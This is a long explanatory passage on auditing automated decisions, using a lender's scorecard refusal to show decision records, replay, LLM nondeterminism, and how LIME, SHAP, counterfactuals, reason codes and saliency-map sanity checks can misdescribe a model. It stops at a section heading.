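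The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined a tax authority with 43 of its own AI models in production. None made a fully automated decision, according to the tax office, but 13 triggered automated actions, and seven of those selected cases for compliance action. The tax office's list of the models gave their names, groupings and running times, but not their purpose, type, data, performance or degree of automation, so an auditor could not have used it to answer even the basic questions in the table above.

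The Australian National Audit Office also found that 74% of the models had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own rules required one. The auditors saw no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for the 14 most recently deployed models. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations, one of which includes setting requirements for reproducibility. The audit did not show whether the tax office could have reproduced an individual result, because it covered governance and the auditors are still developing the capacity to test how such tools behave.

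The Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine government algorithms against a broader set of requirements, which also covered bias and security. Three met them all (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Neither audit provides a failure rate for lenders or employers, but both show that large public bodies can run consequential systems without adequate documentation.

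### Why averages cannot explain one case

System documentation often includes a summary of how much each feature matters. One common measure is permutation importance. An analyst takes a set of past cases with known outcomes and measures the model's accuracy on them. She then shuffles one column, such as years in the job, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures the accuracy again:

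importance of a feature = accuracy on the real data − average accuracy after shuffling that feature

If shuffling a feature's values lowers accuracy from 85% to 78%, the feature's importance is seven percentage points. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times because a single result can be unrepresentative by chance. The measure can understate the importance of features that carry similar information. When income and home value rise together, the model can partly make up for a shuffled income column by using home value.

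A partial dependence plot shows the direction of an effect as well. The analyst sets one feature to the same value *v* for all *n* applicants, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. She repeats this for other values and draws a line through the averages:

PD(v) = [f(v, other features of applicant 1) + … + f(v, other features of applicant n)] ÷ n

Here *f* is the model. For the scorecard, the line for years in the job rises by 30 points a year, which is the effect for every applicant. In a model whose features interact, the average may not match the effect for any applicant. It may also include people who could not exist. Huang and Hooker, in *Knowledge at Wharton*, give the example of an insurance model, where the method pairs a young driver's age with decades of driving history. The model was trained on hardly any such cases, but its outputs for them still count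 towards the average.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model that adds 80 points when an applicant has both a thin credit file (little history of borrowing) and a mobile phone contract. Out of 1,000 applicants, 20 have thin files, and each would score 560 without a contract. The threshold is still 600.

| Applicants | Number | Average score if nobody has a contract | Average score if everybody has one |
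|---|---|---|---|
| Thin credit file | 20 | 560 | 640 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 650 | 650 |
| All | 1,000 | 648.2 | 649.8 |

The partial dependence plot for phone contracts rises by only 1.6 points, which looks flat on a normal chart, but for each of the 20 people with thin files, the contract determines whether they get the loan.

Permutation importance does no better. Suppose half of all applicants have a phone contract, as do half of the 20. Shuffling then changes the value for about ten of the 20 and reverses their decisions. If the model had been right about all 20, its accuracy would fall by one percentage point. If phone contracts are unrelated to repayment in this group, the shuffled decisions will on average be as accurate as the real ones, and the importance will be about zero. The measure can therefore miss a completely arbitrary rule, which is the kind of rule an auditor would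 want to find.

A partial dependence plot can hide effects on large groups too. If a contract added 80 points for half of the applicants and subtracted 80 for the other half, the plot would be flat. An analyst can draw a separate line for each applicant, a method called individual conditional expectation, but Damen and colleagues note that it doesn't scale well. Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers. That would expose the phone rule if somebody thought to look at people with thin files.

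### What to store when the system decides

To reconstruct the refusal, an auditor needs everything that could have changed the outcome. The lender's record might look like this:

| What to store | In the refusal of 3 March | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the model received them | Income 40, years in job 2 | Rerun the case |
| Source of each input | Application form, typed in by a clerk | Trace a wrong value to its origin |
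| Model version | Scorecard, version 4 | Know which formula to rerun |
| Output | 540 | Check the result of the rerun |
| Threshold | 600 | Turn the score into a decision |
| Business rules and their version | Bankruptcy rule, not triggered | Tell a refusal by the model from one by a rule |
| Post-processing, such as rounding or capping | None | Explain a gap between the model's output and the final score |
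| Human actions | Loan officer saw the score and confirmed the refusal | Establish whether a person decided anything |

A system built on a language model needs a longer record. The lender has to keep the full prompt, including standing instructions that the applicant never sees and any documents the software retrieved and added. It also has to keep the sampling settings, such as temperature. A language model produces text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, and temperature controls how random the choice is. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging each tool use, with its parameters and outcome.

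Cobbe, Lee and Singh stress that the record must show what happened, which may differ from what the procedure manual prescribes. They also warn against storing everything. Huge logs are expensive, put people's privacy at risk and can make the relevant entry hard to find.

The best time to write the record is when the system decides. Brandes proposes an automatic check that flags any record created more than 24 hours after its decision, because a reader cannot tell a late but honest account from a rationalisation. Somebody could defeat this check by falsifying the timestamp. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described co-workers who adjusted the content or timing of records, or falsified them.

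### Replaying the refusal

With a complete record, the auditor can replay the decision:

1. She retrieves version 4 of the scorecard and confirms that it is the file the lender was running on 3 March, for example by comparing its digital fingerprint with one in the deployment log.
2. She enters an income of 40 and two years in the job, and gets 400 + 80 + 60 = 540.
3. She compares 540 with the threshold of 600, which gives a refusal.
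4. She runs the business rules and finds that none applies.
5. She checks that the loan officer's entry didn't change the result.
6. She compares the score and the outcome with the recorded ones, and they match.

Now take away the version number. The lender introduced version 5 in April, and the auditor, who doesn't know this, uses it by mistake:

score = 420 + 2 × income in thousands + 20 × years in the job

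For the refused applicant, this gives 420 + 80 + 40 = 540. The replay matches even though the auditor has used the wrong model. The mistake matters once the applicant proves she had been in her job for four years. Under version 4 she would have scored 600 and got the loan, but under version 5 she would have scored only 580. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the clerk's error had made no difference.

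Leaving the threshold out of the record can be just as harmful. If the threshold was 530 on 3 March and the lender raised it to 600 a week later, the applicant's 540 should have got her the loan even with the typing error. An auditor who applied the current threshold would confirm a refusal that broke the lender's own rule. If the threshold had fallen since March, the auditor might instead suspect a refusal that followed the rule.

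### What a matching replay proves

A match shows that this version of the system gives this output for these inputs. If the auditor also has good evidence that the lender was running that version and used those inputs, she can conclude that the system produced the refusal. That evidence must come from outside the record, because a lender could easily invent inputs afterwards that lead to 540.

A match explains the output only if the model is readable, and it doesn't show that the rule was fair. The replay also repeats every error in the inputs, so the "2" that should have been a "4" produces the same wrong score each time, and the match may give the lender false confidence in that score.

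Human judgment, such as a loan officer's, cannot be rerun, so an auditor has to rely on the reasons the officer wrote down at the time. Brandes accepts a record that states which part of a decision cannot be repeated and why, because the reader then knows that a judgment was involved.

There is little public data on how complete decision records are, but Brandes offers a small sample from another field. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post or an account, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. Brandes drew up ten questions that a decision record should answer. The database's format had room for full answers to four, partial answers to two, and no answers to the other four, which include whether anyone could re-derive the decision and how to challenge it. In 18 of 25 statements, each from a different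 platform, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The count is rough because a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. Even so, it suggests that platforms can fill in a prescribed form without recording much about the case.

### When the supplier holds the records

The lender in the example owns its scorecard, but many deployers rent or buy their systems. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), write that a typical decision comes from a chain that can include a software company, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. The deployer owes the affected person an explanation but may hold only part of the evidence. Jankov and Piernot add that companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds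 or post-processing behind a particular result. An employer with such a log could prove that it sent a candidate's CV and received "reject", but it could not rerun the decision under the same conditions.

Public bodies have the same problem. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that a minister had no information about the quality of an algorithm in use or about the documents supporting its compliance with standards. The minister referred the auditors to the supplier.

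A deployer has the most leverage over a supplier before it signs the contract. Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend terms that let it audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. For replay, such terms would need to cover version numbers, notice of changes and continued access to old versions. The *Singapore Consensus* divides responsibility for logging AI agents: developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their logs consistent across organisations. Consistency matters because each organisation's log may be accurate but impossible to match with the others.

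### Models that change or do not repeat themselves

Many deployers use models hosted on the supplier's computers. The supplier can update or replace such a model, sometimes while the deployer's own software stays the same. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, no one else can replay the decisions that depended on it, and the stored output is the best evidence left.

Even an unchanged language model may give different answers to the same input. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the output when two options score almost equally. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,957 recorded runs on two invented office tasks. In one task, agents had to decide whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate suspicious transactions. The table shows how often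 all runs of a case ended in the same recorded decision.

| Model | Where it ran | Cases | Runs per case | Cases with the same decision every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Locally | 50 | 8 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Locally | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hosted | 50 | 3 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hosted | 50 | 3 | 72% |
| Gemini Flash | Hosted | 50 | 3 | 68% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. The comparison also favors the hosted models, because answers are less likely to differ over three runs than over eight. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would give the same answer in every run in 73% of cases over three runs, but in only 43% over eight. GPT-OSS still varied, although the local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, a number that in principle makes random choices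 repeatable.

With such systems, a single matching rerun is weak evidence that the record is accurate, and a single mismatch doesn't show that it is false. The auditor has to run the case many times and count the outcomes. If a hiring system rejected a candidate and rejects her again in 11 of 20 reruns, the original record may be accurate, but her rejection was close to a coin toss, and she has good reason to object.

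The auditor also has to decide what to hold fixed in a rerun. An agent that looks up an applicant's credit file will retrieve the current file, so a faithful replay needs the response stored from the original run. Comparing only the final decisions can hide differences between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool for referring the problem to a human.

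Khatchadourian's own logs had problems that would matter to an auditor. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, "investigate" or "quarantine" depending on the task, and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from real answers. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software never sent that setting, so the provider's default applied. An auditor who relied on the logs to replay those decisions would have used the wrong temperature.

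## How explanations of single decisions are computed

When nobody can understand how a model works by inspecting it, rerunning it on the same case doesn't explain its decision. Post-hoc methods try to find the reason by running the model on altered versions of the case. For example, if a refused applicant's score rises when an analyst enters a higher income, then income played some part in the refusal.

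The methods differ in which alterations they try and how they turn the results into an explanation. Many are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its share in the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of them rest on assumptions someone has to choose. Two analysts can therefore apply the same method to the same refusal and get different explanations without either making a mistake.

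### LIME: a simple model fitted near the case

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model. The analyst needs the case and a way to run the model, but she doesn't have to see inside it. She then takes these steps:

1. She describes the case in yes-or-no terms, such as "income above 50: yes".
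2. She makes many altered copies, often thousands, by switching some of these descriptions off at random.
3. She runs the model on every copy.
4. She gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real case.
5. She fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

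L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which can simply rule out any *g* with more than *K* features. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case *x*:

L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance between the case and the copy. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weights shrink as copies get less similar to the case. The analyst has to choose D, σ, *K*, the number of copies and the yes-or-no descriptions.

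The choice of σ can matter a great deal. Take the earlier tree that adds 80 points only when income is above 50 and time in the job is above three years, and an applicant who meets both conditions. Suppose the analyst tries all four combinations of the two conditions. A copy that fails one condition gets the weight *w*, and the copy that fails both gets *w*², which is what the formula for π gives if D² counts the failed conditions. The best-fitting linear model then credits each feature with 80 ÷ (1 + w) points:

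| Kernel | w | Points credited to income | Points credited to time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | Close to 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 53 | 53 |
| Narrow | 0.1 | 73 | 73 |

With a wide kernel, LIME splits the 80 points evenly between the two conditions. With a narrow kernel, it mainly compares the applicant with people who fail just one condition, and because failing either one loses all 80 points, each condition's score moves closer to 80. Both are reasonable descriptions of the tree, but "income: 53 points" is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel width, σ.

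The medium kernel's linear model also predicts 71 points for the applicant herself, while the tree gives her 80. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models' outputs change too abruptly for any linear model to describe, even close to the case. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies, and an auditor should ask for that figure.

LIME can still expose a bad model whose accuracy looks good. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

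### SHAP: sharing out the difference from average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing what a group earns together among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

Imagine that someone predicts the applicant's score before knowing anything about her. The best guess is the average. As she learns the applicant's features one by one, she revises the guess, and each feature gets credit for the revision it causes. The size of a revision can depend on what she already knew, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The formula for feature *i* is

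φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features, S stands for each possible set of features that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value function v(S) gives the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each order counts for half.

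The scorecard makes this easy, because a feature's SHAP value in the simplest version is its coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 65 and three years in the job, which gives a score of 620. For the refused applicant:

- income: 2 × (40 − 65) = −50
- years in the job: 30 × (2 − 3) = −30

Together these shortfalls account for the whole gap between 620 and 540. US lenders would find the same shortfalls with Regulation B's method of comparing an applicant with all others.

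Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind satisfies three conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when a revised model gives that feature at least as much effect as before. The proof applies only after somebody has chosen v, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this choice is often the most consequential one. The proof therefore doesn't establish that SHAP gives the correct explanation, although a provider might present it that way.

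The choice includes whom to compare the applicant with. She gets 40 points for income and 40 for time in the job when compared with someone who meets neither condition of the 80-point tree. If the comparison is instead with someone who earns as much as she does but has just started work, she gets 0 for income and 80 for time in the job.

Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the limit at roughly 20. KernelSHAP therefore samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights that lead to the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

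### Did postcode count?

The other part of the choice concerns the features that v leaves out. The model needs some value for each of them, and there are two common ways to supply one:

- **Interventional:** draw the missing features from the whole population, independently of the known ones.
- **Observational:** draw them only from people who share the known features.

Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay, using only income. It predicts 0.8 for applicants with a high income and 0.2 for those with a low income. Half the population has a high income, so the average prediction is 0.5. The lender also records whether each applicant lives in a high-income or low-income postcode, and in this population the postcode group always matches the applicant's income.

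A low-income applicant gets 0.2, which is 0.3 below average. To divide up the −0.3, the analyst first needs v for every combination of known features:

| What the analyst knows | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Postcode group only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The versions give different results only when the analyst knows only the applicant's postcode group. The interventional version combines that postcode group with incomes from the whole population, half of which are high, and gives 0.5. The observational version uses only people in her postcode group, who all have low incomes, and gives 0.2.

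There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Interventional: income | Interventional: postcode | Observational: income | Observational: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Postcode first | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Interventional SHAP assigns postcode a value of zero, while observational SHAP assigns it −0.15, the same as income. Both values follow from the methods' definitions. The interventional value correctly shows that the model does not use postcode, since changing it in the software would never change the output. The observational value reflects that someone who knew only the postcode could predict the output perfectly.

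This can happen even when the features don't match perfectly. If postcode group matched income for 90% of people at each income level, observational SHAP would still give −0.12 to postcode and −0.18 to income. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case, with two features that agree only some of the time, and concludes that the observational version can mislead when features are highly correlated.

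Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the observational way. Because those averages are hard to calculate, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example like the postcode one to argue that this approximation was better than the original definition. They reasoned that a model's inputs cause its output, so an analyst who wants one input's effect should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do. TreeSHAP software now offers both versions, so "SHAP value of postcode" is ambiguous unless the lender names the version.

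Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each version and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model measures exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is reset to its average. But that change is also close to what a refused applicant wants to know.

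In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using four features, none of which was body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. The researchers thought this might help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded, but conceded that there are other ways to find this dependence, such as checking the correlations directly.

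An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode needs the interventional version, because the observational version can give the same explanation for a model that uses postcode and one that doesn't. Suppose the lender had used a different model, which ignored income and gave 0.8 to the high-income postcodes and 0.2 to the others. Every existing applicant would get the same output as before, and observational SHAP would again give −0.15 to each feature. Interventional SHAP would give −0.3 to postcode and 0 to income. The choice of model would matter to an applicant whose income rose while she stayed at the same address, because the income model would move her to 0.8 and the postcode model would leave her at 0.2.

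Like a partial dependence plot, that version can run the model on people who don't exist, in this case low-income people in high-income postcodes. This does no harm with such a simple model, but a trained network could produce almost any output for them. The drawback of the observational version, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), is that it needs an additional model of how the features are related.

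### Gradients and Anchors

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the scorecard, the slopes are 2 points per thousand of income and 30 points per year in the job for every applicant. In a neural network, the slopes differ from case to case. They can mislead when an applicant is far below the threshold, because the output may have levelled off there, and a small raise would make no difference even though a large one would.

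Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, considers the whole path from a baseline case x′ to the real case x:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope for feature i on the straight line from x′ to x)

These attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. The analyst has to choose the baseline and can also choose a path other than a straight line. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline matters using a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0). Gradient methods suit neural networks better than decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

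Anchors returns a rule instead of numbers. The rule describes a region around the case in which the model's decision never or almost never changes. For the refused applicant, it might return "income below 45 and less than three years in the job". The highest score in that region is just under 580, so the lender refuses everybody in it. "Income below 70 and at most two years in the job" would be equally correct. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that a case can have several valid anchors.

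The analyst also has to decide how large the region should be and how many exceptions to allow. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) notes that a region containing only the case itself would be perfectly accurate and worthless. The applicant can learn from an anchor which facts were enough for a refusal, but not how to get the loan.

### Counterfactual explanations

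A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. The computer looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f(x′) is the score of the altered case and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying far from the real case. The procedure raises λ, the importance of hitting the target, until the altered case comes close enough to it. The model itself stays fixed throughout.

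For the refusal, x is an income of 40 and two years in the job, and y′ is 600. The applicant would reach 600 with either four years in the job or an income of 70 (400 + 140 + 60). Both changes are valid counterfactuals, and so are many combinations of the two. The distance *d* determines which one the computer returns.

Two years and 30 thousand are in different units, so somebody has to make them comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on it:

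d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

To find the MAD, the analyst works out how far each person is from the median and takes the median of those distances. Changing a feature that varies widely therefore counts as a smaller step. Suppose the lender could calculate the MADs from either of two groups of applicants:

| Change | New score | Distance if the MADs are 10 (income) and 2 (years) | Distance if the MADs are 20 and 1 |
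|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years in the job | 600 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 thousand more income | 600 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One more year and 15 thousand more income | 600 | 2 | 1.75 |

The closest counterfactual is two more years in the job with the first group and a higher income with the second, even though the applicant and the model are the same. The first result also differs from SHAP's, which gave income the larger negative contribution (−50 against −30) when comparing her with the average applicant.

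This formula adds up the scaled differences without squaring them, which tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If the lender squared the differences before adding them, the formula would favor small changes to every feature. With the first pair of MADs, the result would then be 3 thousand more income and 1.8 more years in the job.

Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance changes the result, using a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what input values would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an unscaled distance gave a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. With the MAD formula, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

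An 8.4 is implausible because no student could have that value. An analyst can prevent such results by keeping each feature within its range in the data or by excluding unlikely combinations of features. The first searches also gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues then restricted race to those two values.

A counterfactual may suggest a plausible change that the person can't make. Requiring actionability rules out such changes, usually by excluding features such as age and race from the search. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contesting the decision already made. Requiring actionability helps with recourse but can make contesting harder. After the corrections, every counterfactual for a Black student in the law school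 example changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. If the analysts had excluded race because nobody can change it, they would have lost this evidence. Wachter and colleagues also warn that race may have mattered even when a counterfactual doesn't change it.

Even an actionable change may not work as the applicant expects. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several assumptions behind such advice, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model stays the same over time. Suppose the applicant gets her extra 30 thousand by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job fall to zero, and she scores 400 + 140 + 0 = 540, the same as before. Or suppose she waits two years, but by then the lender uses version 5 of the scorecard, which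 starts from 420 points and adds only 20 per year in the job. She scores 420 + 80 + 80 = 580, and the lender refuses her again.

A lender could offer several counterfactuals so the applicant can choose one that suits her, and Wachter and colleagues think this will often be more helpful than giving only the closest. But there may be far too many to list. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. In the scorecard, neither more income nor more time in the job is necessary, because enough of either is sufficient. Someone, usually an employee of the lender, has to select which changes the applicant hears about.

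### From attributions to "principal reasons"

US lenders usually state their principal reasons for refusing credit as a few short phrases, which the industry calls reason codes. With a complex model, a lender can get them from an attribution method. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with a specific reference case instead of the population average. The procedure looks roughly like this:

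1. Choose one or more approved applicants as references.
2. Replace a reference's features with the refused applicant's, one at a time and in every order, and average the effect of each replacement on the output.
3. If there are several references, average the results over them.
4. Combine related features into groups, if the lender wants to (some methods do this before step 2).
5. Rank the features or groups by how much they hurt the applicant, and keep the top few.
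6. Replace each one with a standard phrase.

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with two people it approved:

| Approved applicant | Score | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, three years in the job | 610 | 40 | 30 |
| Income 40, four years in the job | 600 | 0 | 60 |
| Average of the two | 605 | 20 | 45 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and time in the job in both the second comparison and the average of the two. In every row, the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between her score and the reference score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cautions that this exact match shows only that the calculation accounts for the chosen comparison, not that the references are appropriate.

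Grouping can change the order too. Suppose that on another lender's scorecard, an applicant loses 20 points on income and 15, 12 and 10 points on three features of her credit cards. Income comes first if the lender ranks the features separately, but the card features come first, with 37 points, if it groups them. The lender then has to decide what to call the group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes that a bad result for card debt as a whole doesn't show whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and an applicant would respond differently to each. In models whose features interact, a group's Shapley value generally isn't the sum of its members' values, so the lender can't rely on adding up the output of standard TreeSHAP.

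The lender must also choose the scale of the model's output. *Explaining Adverse Actions* prefers log-odds, a transformation of the probability of default, because developers usually fit such models on that scale. When features interact, the choice of scale can change how they rank.

Some of these choices follow from the law. Regulation B allows lenders to give as reasons only factors they actually considered or scored, so a lender shouldn't use observational SHAP, which could list postcode as a reason even if the model never used it. Others have no obvious answer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks possible notices of a fixed length by their average baseline Shapley contribution. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices,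 but the method's mathematical properties can't justify the rest.

The notice the applicant receives omits most of the calculation. For the comparison with the two approved applicants, it might list "length of employment" and "income". The applicant can't tell that one counted more than twice as much as the other, or whom the lender compared her with. If the reasons came from the 80-point tree, she also couldn't tell that the two features counted only in combination.

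The notice also doesn't state what would have been enough for approval. If the lender had compared her with the average applicant, the main reason given for refusing her would have been income. But raising her income to the average of 65 would bring her score to only 590, and the lender would still refuse her.

The notice may also omit the values that the lender used. For example, a clerk might mistakenly record two years of employment for an applicant who has held her job for four. If the notice gives only "length of employment" as a reason, she might conclude that the lender considers four years too short. If it also included the recorded figure, she would see the mistake immediately.

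## Why an explanation can misdescribe the model without anyone intending it

Suppose the lender now uses a neural network, explains each refusal with standard software, and passes on the software's output unaltered. The explanation can still misdescribe how the network reached its decision, and the lender may not notice because the usual checks on explanations are also flawed.

### How researchers test an explanation

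Many tests work by removal. The analyst replaces each feature with a neutral value, such as the average, and checks whether the sizes of the resulting changes in the output match the explanation's ranking. If the explanation ranks income first, replacing the applicant's income should change the output more than replacing a low-ranked feature.

Removing features one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose a model adds 80 points when income is above 50 *or* time in the job is above three years, and an applicant meets both conditions. Replacing either feature alone with a low value leaves her score unchanged, so neither appears to matter, but replacing both lowers it by 80 points.

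The altered cases may also be unlike any real applicant, as with partial dependence plots. In an image experiment in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps of "important" pixels from a network with random weights scored slightly better on a removal test than random noise, but much worse than maps from the trained network. An explanation can therefore score better than noise partly because of how the network is built, even if the network has learned nothing.

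One remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), is to blank out a feature for everybody, train a new model on the altered data and measure how much accuracy drops. This avoids the strange inputs, but the new model isn't the one that refused the applicant. The earlier lender's deployed model used only income, in a population where postcode group always matched income. A new model trained without income would learn to use postcode and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly rate income as worthless.

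Researchers can also generate data from a known formula, train a model on it and compare the explanations with the formula. They know how the data were produced, but the model may not have learned the formula.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Only 35.3% of the people they surveyed used quantitative measures, while 44.1% compared the explanation with expert knowledge, which mostly tests whether it is plausible.

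### Maps that survived a scrambled network

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, highlighting the pixels that the method credits with the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the image, and recomputed the map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so the maps should have changed beyond recognition.

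Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which marks broad regions of the picture, did change. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same on every network and dataset. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Both kinds of guided map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

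With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. The method multiplies slopes by the input, so the picture stays visible whatever the slopes are. SHAP does something similar on a scorecard, where it multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average. Someone with a very unusual income will therefore tend to see income near the top of the list under many different scorecards.

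In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, as a sensible explanation might.

Later work qualified the results for particular methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient-times-input, a relative of integrated gradients, so that the original shape disappeared from the maps as it should. On chest X-rays, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM passed a version of the weight test. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than maps of two randomly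 chosen X-rays typically are. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports Yona and Greenfeld's 2021 finding that the result of the test depends on the data, so researchers shouldn't rank methods by it alone. A provider that cites a published pass has therefore not shown that the method would pass on the provider's own model and applicants.

The test remains in use, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it isn't sufficient, because if someone reversed the sign of every SHAP value, the results would still change whenever the model did, and they would pass while describing every decision backwards. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new kind of image classifier and took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions were what the model really sees, but the test can't support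 that conclusion.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

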